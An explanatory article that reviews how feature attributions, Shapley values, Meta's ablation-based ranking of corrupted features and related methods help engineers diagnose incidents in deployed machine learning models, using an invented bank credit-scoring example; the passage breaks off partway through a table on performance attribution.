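# Using explanations to diagnose, classify and respond to incidents in production AI systems

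## What do people who run AI systems need explained when something goes wrong?

Banks, shops, factories and public bodies use machine learning models to score loan applications, flag suspicious payments, forecast demand and answer questions. A deployed model can start giving bad results while the software around it runs normally. An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system behaves badly enough that someone may have to act. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a running system so that people notice incidents in time. They then have to find out what happened and choose a response. Explainable AI, a family of techniques for presenting a model's outputs or inner workings in terms people can understand, is one of the tools available to help them.

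In an invented example, a bank uses a model to score credit applications, and on most days it approves about 40% of applicants. One Tuesday morning it is approving 65%. No server is down, the logs contain no errors, and every applicant gets a score as quickly as usual. The engineer on duty wants to know what caused the jump, whether it is an incident, and if so, what type. She needs some idea of its criticality, meaning how much harm it does and how soon someone must act, and she has to decide what to do. The data scientists who built the model are away until Thursday, so she would also like to know what will happen if everyone waits for them.

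Her answers will depend on each other. If a marketing campaign has brought in wealthier customers, 65% may be the right figure, and switching off the model would turn away good business. If the field for existing debts has arrived empty since midnight and the software reads an empty field as zero, the bank is lending to people who cannot repay, and it makes more of these loans every hour. In that case she can send new applications to human underwriters at once. This is mitigation, which limits the harm and can start before she knows the cause. Repair removes the cause, here by restoring the data feed, so she has to find the cause first. A no-action scenario is an estimate of what the bank would lose by Thursday if it left the system alone.

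### Why the cause is hard to see

Ordinary software tends to fail with a crash or an error message, but *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning systems as failing silently, through wrong decisions. A team usually first sees a change in the statistics of the data, and many such changes are harmless.

A bank's credit model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its input variables, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, are called features (X). The label (Y) is the true outcome, here whether the borrower repaid, and the bank can check predictions against it. Developers fit the model to past data so that it approximates P(Y|X), the probability of repayment for an applicant with given features. Several things can then go wrong, and they need different repairs.

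Feature corruption occurs when an upstream fault gives a feature wrong or missing values. For example, the applicants are similar to last week's, but a customer who owes €12,000 appears in the data as owing nothing. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of inputs to outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. The marketing campaign would be an example if people with a given income and debt still repay as often as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, as when interest rates rise and applicants with the same income and debts default more often.

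Concept drift alone would not change the approval rate, because the same applications would still get the same scores. The bank would discover the drift months later, from loan defaults. A sudden jump in approvals therefore suggests a change in the inputs or the software. Someone may have released a new version of the model or lowered the score needed for approval.

The most direct way to check any of these guesses would be to compare predictions with outcomes, but the bank cannot do that right away because outcome labels arrive late. Some never arrive, since a rejected applicant gets no loan and so never shows whether he would have repaid it. Practitioners described the same difficulty to Leest and colleagues. For example, when a service recommends one item, its operators cannot observe how the user would have responded to another. Without labels, a team can see that the data have changed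 but not whether the model has got worse. Leest and colleagues also point out that neither the source nor the size of a change is enough to determine whether anyone should intervene.

Their evidence comes from seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In six of the seven sessions, teams kept statistics on predictions, such as the share of positive ones. In five they kept statistics on the features that reach the model, such as the rate of missing values, and in four they tracked outcomes such as conversion rates. In only two did teams have a data lineage graph, which shows which tables and jobs feed which features. An engineer needs that graph to trace an empty debts field back to the job that broke. In only one did teams record the version of the decision policy, the rules that turn scores into approvals.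 Seven sessions are too few for percentages, but they suggest that teams often have the data to notice a jump like the bank's and lack the records to trace it.

### Where the five questions come from

An interview study from manufacturing covers the cause, type and criticality of a problem, the action to take and the result of inaction. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 semi-structured interviews, held remotely and lasting 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees came from Siemens, the German industrial company, and from startups, technical associations and research institutes. Nineteen interviews concerned industrial automation, seven startups, five autonomous vehicles, three research institutes and two technical associations. Data scientists were the largest group, although the paper's text gives their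 number as 19 and its table as 11. The rest included researchers, safety and certification engineers, team leads, managers, sales staff, two service technicians and one domain expert, meaning someone who knows the process a model predicts but doesn't specialize in models.

Decker and colleagues summarized what they heard about monitoring and maintenance in a table of 14 requirements for explanation tools. Five consecutive rows correspond to the engineer's questions.

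| What an explanation tool should provide | The bank's version |
|---|---|
| Root cause analysis for errors | Which change produced the extra approvals? |
| The type of error or incident | Broken data, new customers or a software release? |
| Criticality and urgency | How many bad loans per hour, and how large? |
| Recommended actions | Pause automatic approval, or go back to last week's version? |
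| What-if scenarios if nobody starts an action | What will the bank have lost by Thursday? |

Root cause analysis here means tracing a failure back to the change or fault that produced it. The other nine requirements include showing which features matter, how certain a result is and whether the data distribution has shifted. They also include suggestions for adjusting the model and help in talking to domain experts.

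The interviewees could not agree on who would do the monitoring. Some named service technicians, operators and automation engineers, while others thought it required deep knowledge of AI. They also disagreed about what to monitor. Some would watch the model and some the data, while others would track a business figure such as throughput and investigate the AI only when that figure fell. A data scientist may be content with a chart of feature scores, but a technician on a factory floor needs the same information in terms of machines and sensors. Decker and colleagues found wide agreement that explanations help only when they use terms familiar to the reader.

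The needs in the table may differ from those of a bank or a hospital, because more than half of the interviews concerned industrial automation. All six authors worked at Siemens, the only company they name, and they do not say how many of the 36 interviewees worked there. They also started from written hypotheses, one of which was that explainable AI "can support root cause analysis, commissioning, and other tasks", so the evidence they report that practitioners want root cause analysis partly reflects what they assumed at the start. The hypotheses do not mention the type of an incident, its criticality, recommended actions or the result of inaction, which makes it somewhat more likely that the interviewees raised those themselves.

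Readers cannot check this, because the researchers promised anonymity and print no direct quotations. They also don't report how many people voiced each requirement, so a wish that one manager mentioned in passing would look the same in the table as a demand from every data scientist in the sample.

Other work supports some of the five questions better than others. Leest and colleagues asked focus groups to walk through real incidents, using neutral prompts about how an incident surfaced and how the team had found its cause. They sorted the information people used into six activities: validating a system against its outcomes, detecting faults, localising them in the flow of data, identifying root causes, verifying correctness and interpreting shifts. Cause is prominent among these activities, and interpreting a shift is close to asking what type of incident it is. An earlier interview study,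 summarised in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), gives some support to the question about recommended actions. Its participants wanted meaningful alerts that did not overload them, and suggestions for improvement.

The no-action scenario has the least support, appearing in only one row of one table across these studies. It is still a reasonable question, one an engineer faces when deciding whether to wake a colleague at night, but none of the studies measured how many operators want a formal answer.

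### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution is the explainable AI technique that people most often use to look for the cause of a problem. It scores each feature by how much it contributed to a model's output. One of the most popular ways to compute these scores uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players.

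In words: let the features enter the calculation one at a time, in some order, and note how far each one moves the output as it enters. Do the same for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its movements. In symbols, for feature *i* out of a set *N* of features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

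*S* is any group of features that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* have known values. The term in square brackets is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Suppose the bank's model has only two features, income and existing debts, and its score runs from 0 to 1. The average applicant scores 0.40, and one applicant on Tuesday scores 0.75. With only her income known, her score would be 0.50; with only her debts known, it would be 0.60. Adding income first raises the score by 0.10, and adding debts then raises it by another 0.25. Adding debts first raises it by 0.20, and adding income then raises it by another 0.15. Averaging over the two orders gives debts a Shapley value of 0.225 and income a value of 0.125. These sum to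 0.35, the difference between her score and the average. Shapley values always account for the whole of this difference, which is a large part of their appeal.

To compute *v(S)*, the software has to fill in any missing inputs, because most models cannot run without them. It commonly draws their values from a reference set of other applicants, runs the model many times and averages the results. The Shapley values therefore depend on the reference set. For an incident, a natural choice is to draw that set from a control window, a period before the suspected failure, and compare it with data from the incident window, the period in which the system seems to be failing.

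The other problem is the amount of computation required. A model with 20 features has 1,048,576 possible groups of features, and each needs its own value of *v*. Decker and colleagues cite a proof that the exact computation is intractable even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, so engineers rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. The people Decker and colleagues interviewed named the computation required as an obstacle to using explanations in deployed systems, along with a shortage of people able to interpret the results. Some also doubted whether the methods could handle complex models or questioned their strict assumptions.

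An attribution describes the model's calculation. The applicant's empty debts field contributes 0.225 to her score whether she has no debts or owes €12,000 and the data feed is broken, because the model receives a zero in both cases. A single attribution can therefore direct an engineer to the debts field, but she needs a comparison over time or against another data source to tell whether anything is wrong with it.

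### Where explanations enter the work of monitoring

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic publications and 57 were gray literature (preprints, technical reports, blogs and the websites of monitoring tools). They sorted the techniques they found into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond.

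At the bank, the team would define its monitoring by choosing the approval rate as one of its metrics, taking the previous month as a baseline and setting an alarm for any departure of more than five percentage points. At the observe stage, software collects the evidence by recording the features, score and decision for each application. Detection means comparing Tuesday's figures with the baseline and finding the departure, and notification means sending a message to the engineer's phone. At the analyze stage, people work out the cause and severity of the problem and whether the alarm was valid. The respond stage covers actions that change the system, so Naveed and colleagues do not count an approach that only raises an alert. The response techniques in their sources are guardrails, which automatically block or alter unacceptable outputs, and automated retraining.

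Feature attributions are used at two of these stages. At the detect stage, software can compute them continuously and flag when the features driving the predictions change relative to a baseline, which Naveed and colleagues list as feature attribution drift. At the analyze stage, a person reads the attribution scores to find a root cause.

The second use is uncommon. Among the analysis techniques in the review, inspection of logs and traces is fairly prominent, while Naveed and colleagues found root cause analysis by feature attribution to be "much less common". (A trace is the recorded sequence of an AI application's steps, such as prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs.) Yet the same sources show a need for it. Difficulty isolating a root cause across a system's components is the most frequently reported of the review's 19 challenges, mentioned in 31 sources. Lack of skills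 and unclear responsibilities within organisations come next, with 30. Detection and alerting are mostly automated, but analysis remains largely manual or only partly automated.

The sources' subject matter explains part of the gap between logs and attributions. Thirty-eight of the 94 sources deal only with generative AI, where engineers rely on logs and traces, while attribution is associated with older predictive models. Thirty-nine are tool websites, many of which advertise products without formally testing whether they work. The review therefore shows what researchers and vendors write about, which may differ from what engineers do during an incident.

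Another, simpler reason to start with the logs is that many causes lie outside the model. If someone at the bank lowered the score needed for approval from 0.60 to 0.45, for instance, the features, scores and attributions would be the same as on Monday, and only a record of the change would explain the extra loans. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers: the preparation of data, the model's own path from input to output, the orchestration of agents (systems in which a language model plans steps and uses tools), the computing infrastructure, and the application in which people use the results. None of their 94 sources covers monitoring of all five layers, and only eight cover four. Attribution explains only the model's path. Diagnosing a fault that starts in one layer and shows up in another requires evidence from both.

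Standards bodies have begun to take an interest in these problems. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined a review of 87 papers with three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a wider consortium. They separate gaps, which are areas that have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. Three gaps run through every kind of monitoring:

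- the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools
- the lack of direct visibility into a model's properties, including its components, its reasoning and its use of data
- an immature system for sharing information, including information about incidents.

They also identify gaps in checking whether a system still works as intended, including the lack of systematic ways to compare models and the difficulty of setting performance baselines and the thresholds that should trigger action. They class detecting drift, finding true outcomes to check against, and piecing together logs from scattered infrastructure as barriers, meaning problems that people know about but have not overcome. The gaps they list elsewhere include costs beyond computing, how users behave and what they intend, violations of terms of service, and harms too diffuse for a report on a single incident.

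The document concentrates on generative AI, and its workshop quotations come from notes, so it doesn't show how common each complaint is among operators. But the engineer at the bank would recognise several of them. Under visibility, one attendee wanted behaviour to be explainable, and another asked whether there is any way to backtrack after harm has occurred. Rao and colleagues also record the complaint that it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". That complaint is about guidance and procedure, so a better explanation of the cause would address only part of it. Somebody still needs the authority to pause the approvals, and Rao and colleagues list who is responsible for remediating incidents as an open question.

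## Can feature attributions show which input went wrong?

The engineer at the bank needs to explain a jump in approvals, but she has too many data feeds to check by hand in one morning. A single applicant's attribution can't show what caused the jump, so she could compare attributions from before and during it, and start with the features whose influence changed most. Meta built a system on this idea for its advertising models. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works and how it performed in tests.

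Meta's models predict how likely a person is to engage with an advertisement. One model can have thousands of features, which come from hundreds of data pipelines (programs that collect and process data) and from other models. Unlike the bank, Meta finds out quickly whether its predictions were right. It divides the number of engagements the model predicted by the number that occurred, and people investigate when this ratio moves far from 1. The cause may be a change in users' behaviour, a fault in the infrastructure or the model, or feature corruption. The attribution method is meant to find corrupted features quickly, because the models keep learning from new data and a corrupted feature also harms their later training.

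### How Meta ranks the suspects

The method starts with two samples of logged inputs, one from the incident window and one from a control window. It does not need labels, which Meta's software takes several minutes to a few hours to attach to the inputs. Engineers run both samples through the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that has not trained on data from either window. Because the checkpoint is the same, any difference in the attributions comes from the inputs and not from a damaged copy of the model. The engineers use separate hardware in case a fault in the production machines caused the incident.

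Vishnampet and colleagues tried two control windows: the hour before the incident, and the same hour on the previous day. The second gave less noise for features that follow a daily rhythm. The bank would compare nine o'clock on Tuesday with nine o'clock on Monday. (For a Monday incident the previous day is a Sunday, so a bank might do better to go back a week.)

The software then takes each logged example, replaces one feature with a fixed baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the prediction moves. It repeats this for every feature. The technique, known as feature ablation, needs one model run per feature for each example, far fewer than exact Shapley values. If $p_i$ is the original prediction for example *i* and $\tilde p_{ij}$ is the prediction after the software replaces feature *j*, the local score is

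$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{\tilde p_{ij}}{p_i} & \text{if } y'_i = 1 \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-\tilde p_{ij}}{1-p_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y'_i$ stands in for the missing label. It equals 1 if the original prediction is above a fixed threshold and 0 if it is below. The logarithm mirrors the loss function that developers typically use to train such models.

Suppose the bank used this method with a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of zero for existing debts. An applicant who owes €12,000 scores 0.40. With her debts set to zero, she would score 0.60, so the local score for debts is log(0.40/0.60), or about −0.41. If her debts field arrives empty, the model already receives a zero, so replacing it with the baseline changes nothing and the local score is 0.

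To get from single applicants to the model as a whole, the software computes a global importance for each feature:

$$I_j = c_j \times \operatorname{median}\{\,|w_{ij}| : w_{ij} \neq 0\,\}$$

The coverage $c_j$ is the share of examples in which the local score is not zero. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the mean. It is taken over only the nonzero scores, because otherwise any feature missing in more than half of the examples would always have a median of zero.

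On Monday, say, 80% of the bank's applicants have a non-zero score for debts and the median size of those scores is 0.05, so the importance of debts is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040. On Tuesday one of the feeds that supply debts fails. Coverage drops to 30%, the median size of the non-zero scores stays at 0.05, and the importance falls to 0.015. The software computes this change for every feature and ranks the features by the size of the change, whether up or down. An expert receives the top 30, along with each feature's change in coverage and rank, and traces these features back through the pipelines to look for a common fault.

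The ranking cannot replace the expert. If the marketing campaign had brought in many customers with no debts, coverage would have fallen in the same way and debts would have ranked just as high.

Meta uses 10,000 examples per window, a number that Vishnampet and colleagues chose by resampling the data until the estimates of importance were stable enough. For a model with about 1,000 features, one investigation takes 10,000 × 1,000 × 2, or about 20 million, model runs. These can run in parallel, and a company of Meta's size has enough computing power for them. A small team with a slow model would have to use fewer examples or test fewer features.

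### What the tests showed

Vishnampet and colleagues compared their ranking with one that needs no extra model runs. The second method measures the correlation between each feature's values and the model's predictions in each window, then ranks features by how much that correlation has changed. They tested the methods on 11 cases. In the first ten, they corrupted the same dataset in different ways, and in the last they simulated a corruption that Meta had dealt with in production. The two right-hand columns show how many corrupted features each method placed in its top 30.

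| Case | Corruption | Features corrupted | Attribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Number cubed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Category stuck at one wrong value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Three random features missing in all examples | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Three random features missing in half of the examples | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Two important and two unimportant features missing in all examples | 4 | 2 | 0 |
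| 7 | Two important and two unimportant features missing in half of the examples | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | Random half of a list of IDs removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Most recent half of a list of IDs removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Weights in a list of IDs set to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Encoded values from another model divided by ten | 2 | 2 | not run |

The attribution method found 15 of the 22 corrupted features, a recall of 68%, while correlation found 7 of 20, or 35%. The totals differ because correlation has no result for case 11. On the ten cases that both methods attempted, attribution found 13 of the 20 corrupted features and correlation found 7. Attribution also placed at least one corrupted feature in the top 30 in every case, while correlation did so in five cases out of ten. This matters because, in Meta's experience, features that fail together usually have a common cause, and one of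 them is enough to lead an expert to it. If the test model had about 1,000 features, a random list of 30 would contain any given corrupted feature 3% of the time.

Correlation did better in case 5, where it found all three features and attribution found one. Vishnampet and colleagues do not explain this result. Part of the reason may be that a feature missing from half of the examples loses only about half of its importance, which is a small change if it had little to begin with. A feature missing from all examples is constant, so its correlation with anything is undefined, which may have hurt the correlation method in cases 4 and 6. A team that already logs its features and predictions could run both methods.

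The attribution method tends to miss features that the model hardly uses. Vishnampet and colleagues found that when features in the less important half disappear completely, predictions change by 0.12% on average and by 1% at most, so missing such a feature does little harm to the ranking's main purpose. But a feature can be unimportant before a fault and very important during it. In case 11, both corrupted features had low importance until the corruption multiplied the size of their decoded values by 30,000. Their importance then rose from 0.0029 to 0.6282 and from 0.0082 to 1.1794, which put them in the top two places. Meta later added a normalization step to the model to make it less sensitive to extreme input values.

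The tests are much less informative about false alarms. No case had more than four corrupted features, so at least 26 of the 30 features on every list were intact. Vishnampet and colleagues say the results confirm their hypothesis that the method has high precision as well as high recall, but they report only recall. They also include no case in which the anomaly had some other cause, such as a change in users' behaviour, so it's unclear how a list of 30 intact features would differ from one that included a corrupted feature. When Meta ran the comparison continuously, to detect incidents as well as investigate them, it suffered from "low precision of alerting for feature corruptions". Engineers found it hard to distinguish corrupted features from other kinds of drift. They kept the continuous system because computing scores in advance saves time once an investigation begins.

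An intact feature can also move up the ranking because a different feature broke. Suppose an applicant scores 0.60, and replacing her income with its baseline would lower that to 0.48. The local score for income is log(0.48/0.60), or −0.22. Now her debts field arrives empty and her score jumps to 0.80. Replacing income lowers it only to 0.71, so the local score for income is log(0.71/0.80), or −0.12. A logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the features before converting the total into a probability, would give roughly these numbers. Income has lost almost half of its importance even though the income data are correct. An engineer should therefore use the ranking to decide which feeds to check first.

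### The choice of baseline

In the two-feature example of Shapley values, an applicant's debts of zero contributed 0.225 to her score because she was compared with the average applicant. Under Meta's method, the same debts would contribute nothing because they are compared with zero. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a team has to choose the baseline that suits its purpose.

Meta wants to find corrupted features, so Vishnampet and colleagues set three requirements for the baseline. It must be the same in both windows so that the two importances are comparable. It must be easy to obtain. It must not depend on recent data, because a feature's ordinary distribution drifts over days and seasons, and a baseline that drifted with it could make a healthy feature look suspicious. They therefore use a fixed number for each numerical feature, a special "unknown" value for categories,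 and a vector of zeros for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent things such as users or items). The model has seen these values before because they also replace missing data during training.

As a result, missing data are easy to spot, because when a feature goes missing, its local scores become zero and its coverage drops. But any false value close to the default also looks unimportant. Vishnampet and colleagues do not report how recall would have changed with another baseline.

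Other experiments suggest that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested whether Integrated Gradients can show how a model responds to changes in a feature. This method adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. A baseline of average feature values generally did worse than one of minimum values, and often neither did much better than guessing. They point out that nobody can tell in advance which baseline is right without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. Meta's situation is somewhat easier because its engineers can corrupt features on purpose and check whether a given baseline helps to find them.

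### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

Meta reduces each feature to one number per window, which hides some changes. For example, local scores can swap signs without changing their typical size. Vishnampet and colleagues accept this because they consider it uncommon in practice. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) keep more of the information by comparing the full distributions of attributions.

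Their procedure also starts with a trained model and two sets of data, one held back from the original data and one new. They compute a vector of attributions for each example, usually Shapley values, and label it old or new. Then they train a classifier to distinguish the old vectors from the new ones. They measure its success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new example a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and means that the classifier found no change in how the model uses its inputs. A clearly higher AUC indicates an explanation shift. To identify inputs that may have gone wrong, the engineer can then examine which features the classifier relied on.

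Comparing the distributions of feature attributions can reveal changes that tests of individual inputs miss. In an earlier version of *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) generated 50,000 examples with two unrelated features and another 50,000 in which the same features had a correlation of 0.2. The distribution of each individual feature stayed the same. A standard statistical test on the inputs showed no sign of a change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, but the same test on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

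This happens because they trained the model to predict the product of the two features. A perfect model of a product $x_1 x_2$, where both features average zero, gives each feature a Shapley value of $x_1 x_2 / 2$. This averages zero while the features are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2, the average product is 0.2, so each feature's average attribution rises to 0.1. The attributions can therefore reflect a relationship between inputs if the model uses that relationship. If a model only adds up its features, a change in their correlation will affect each feature's attribution, taken on its own, only if the attribution method accounts for correlations and recalculates them from the new data. Mougan and colleagues do this in their mathematical example of a linear model, whereas Meta uses a fixed baseline. Recalculating the correlations means that a change in the attributions can come partly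 from the method's new reference data.

The comparison has an advantage in two other situations. If a feature changes but the model ignores it, a test on the inputs raises an alarm, while the feature's attributions stay at zero. If two features change in ways that cancel out, the distribution of predictions can stay the same while the attributions change. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, whose ranges then swap. At the bank, applicants with lower incomes and lower debts might produce the usual 40% approval rate, so someone watching only that rate would miss the change.

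An engineer could catch some of this without attributions. When Mougan and colleagues trained a classifier on the raw inputs, it also detected the change in correlation, but it reacted to the unused feature as well. Attributions therefore help mainly by filtering out changes that do not affect the model and by pointing to the features involved.

They also tried the method on US census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The classifier had the most trouble telling California in 2018 from California in 2014. It recognised Puerto Rico most easily, and citizenship status contributed most to the difference there. This is plausible, but no one had broken a feature in the census data, so the test cannot show how often the method identifies the feature at fault.

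The method cannot detect concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because concept drift on its own changes neither the model's inputs nor its scores, and so leaves the attributions unchanged. In the first version of *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) give an apparent counterexample in which Shapley values reveal such a change, but they trained a second model on the new outcomes and compared its attributions with those of the first. A team with the labels to do that could use them to detect the drift directly. In later versions, they state that explanation shift cannot detect concept drift or predict how far performance has fallen.

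### When performance falls and attributions stay the same

Attributions can also look reassuring in cases other than concept drift. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) changed the inputs of working models and found several cases in which performance dropped while the most important features kept their ranks. They propose a remedy that combines four detectors, the Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability (FMMO).

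Researchers trained two common types of model, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, on five datasets, then added noise to the test inputs without retraining. One type of noise was Gaussian (random disturbances that follow a bell curve). The other, which they call uniform, multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down. They computed Shapley values before and after adding the noise, averaged their absolute size for each feature, and checked whether the top 3, 5 and 10 features were still the same and in the same order.

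The clearest result comes from an artificial dataset of 25,000 examples with 20 features. Gaussian noise reduced the random forest's AUC from 94.71% to 84.55%, but the top five features and their order did not change. Someone who looked only at a chart of those five would have seen no sign of a problem.

In other rows of their results, the attributions did change when the model's performance fell. On data about crime in American communities, uniform noise reduced the random forest's AUC from 90.16% to 81.09%, and only one of the original top three features remained in the top three. The AUC fell by more than five percentage points in five of the experiments with added noise. The top three features kept their order in three of those and changed drastically in the other two, both of which used the crime data.

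In several of the remaining cases, stable attributions were the correct result. When Zafar and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a survey of consumer spending, the random forest's AUC went from 87.00% to 86.99%. An alarm would have been a distraction, because the model performed almost exactly as well as before.

The experiments are also a weaker test of Meta's method than they may seem. Zafar and colleagues added noise to many features at once. If all of the features become less reliable together, their order of importance may well stay the same, whereas a single broken feed changes one feature relative to the rest. The order of the top few features is also a coarse measure, because Debts can lose a third of its importance and still rank first. Meta ranks features by the size of that loss, and Mougan and colleagues compare entire distributions. Either method might have detected changes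 that don't show up in a list of the top five features, but Zafar and colleagues did not run those methods on the same data.

Feature attributions are not designed to reveal some harms, such as unequal error rates between groups. Zafar and colleagues tested a model on COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants and whether they were later arrested again. When they disturbed the features for age and race, the share of people the model wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after, so a chart of the top five did not show that it had been disturbed. Finding the disparity requires outcomes for each group, which may not arrive for months in a live system.

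FMMO issues an alert if any one of its detectors does. Besides the Shapley values, it uses a classifier on the inputs, an estimate of performance based on the model's own confidence, and a simple decision tree that imitates the model. It issued an alert in every experiment, but every experiment contained a change in the data. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for false alarms and that the framework could produce many. The spending survey supports this concern. When noise had lowered the random forest's performance by a hundredth of a percentage point, only two of the imitation tree's top five features were still in its top five. At that sensitivity, FMMO would alert the bank's engineer most mornings.

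### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Zafar and colleagues show that attributions can fail in particular experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about using an attribution to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether an applicant's score would rise or fall if her income went up slightly. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, it scores each feature as if that feature's function stood alone.

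The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model belong to a sufficiently flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size. Under these conditions, any rule for deciding on the basis of the attribution alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the person accepts the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when it is true, each calculated for the worst model in the family. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for both. Any guess that ignores the attribution gives a total of 1, and by the theorem, no way of using the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

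Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. It gives 0.40 at the baseline of €2,000 a month and 0.60 to an applicant who earns €3,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.20. That holds whether the score rises steadily with income or peaks at €2,500 and is falling at €3,000, so the applicant cannot learn from the attribution whether a raise would help her. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in flexible models any attribution can occur with any kind of local behaviour.

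The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior very near an input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

The theorem does not formally apply to Meta's ranking of suspect features, because feature ablation is not complete, meaning that its scores need not add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. For example, if a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, and the baseline is zero, replacing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the actual difference. The theorem does apply to Shapley values,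 but Mougan and colleagues use them to test whether the inputs have changed. With a fixed model and a fixed baseline, an attribution depends only on the inputs. If the attributions in the incident window have a different distribution from those in the control window, and the difference is not due to chance, the inputs must have changed. That conclusion is valid even if the attributions cannot be used to predict how a small raise would affect an applicant's result.

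The reverse does not hold, since inputs can change without changing the attributions. A change in the inputs also doesn't prove that the top-ranked feature is the corrupted one, as the example of income and debts shows.

Correlated features can also make attributions misleading. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much of the same information. The proof depends on different models fitting the data about equally well. If income and monthly rent are closely related, one version of the bank's model may rely on income and the next on rent. If the engineer compared Monday's attributions from one version with Tuesday's from a retrained one, the ranking might change even though nothing was wrong with the data. This is a good reason to use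 a single checkpoint for both windows, as Meta does.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out, which is more direct than reading attributions. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false positives. Feature ablation is already close to this, since it measures what happens when a field takes its default value.

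After using the ranking to identify the debts field as a suspect, the engineer can take a thousand of Tuesday's applications, fill in the correct debts from a credit bureau and run the model again. If the approval rate drops from 65% to around 40%, the debts field accounts for the jump. If it stays at 65%, she can rule out the debts field and try the next feature.

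## How much of a performance loss did each change cause?

Filling in the correct debts can show how many of Tuesday's extra approvals came from the broken feed, but not how many of them were mistakes, and only the mistakes cost the bank money. An input can shift a lot without doing harm if the model hardly uses it or if the shift changes only scores far from the approval threshold. A shift can even improve results, for instance if a campaign brings in customers whose repayment is easy to predict.

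In practice, many inputs tend to shift together. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The model was right for 70% of general patients but only 53% of patients with heart failure. The average of nearly every input differed significantly between the two groups, so a list of changed inputs was little help. The researchers therefore set out to explain the 17-point drop directly through performance attribution, which means dividing a change in a model's performance among the changes that produced it.

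### Dividing a loss between two changes

Suppose the bank's debts feed broke (change A) at the same time as a marketing campaign brought in younger customers (change B). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the bank eventually learns whether each applicant could have repaid.

| What changed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 0 |
| A only | 79% | 6 |
| B only | 84% | 1 |
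| A and B | 75% | 10 |

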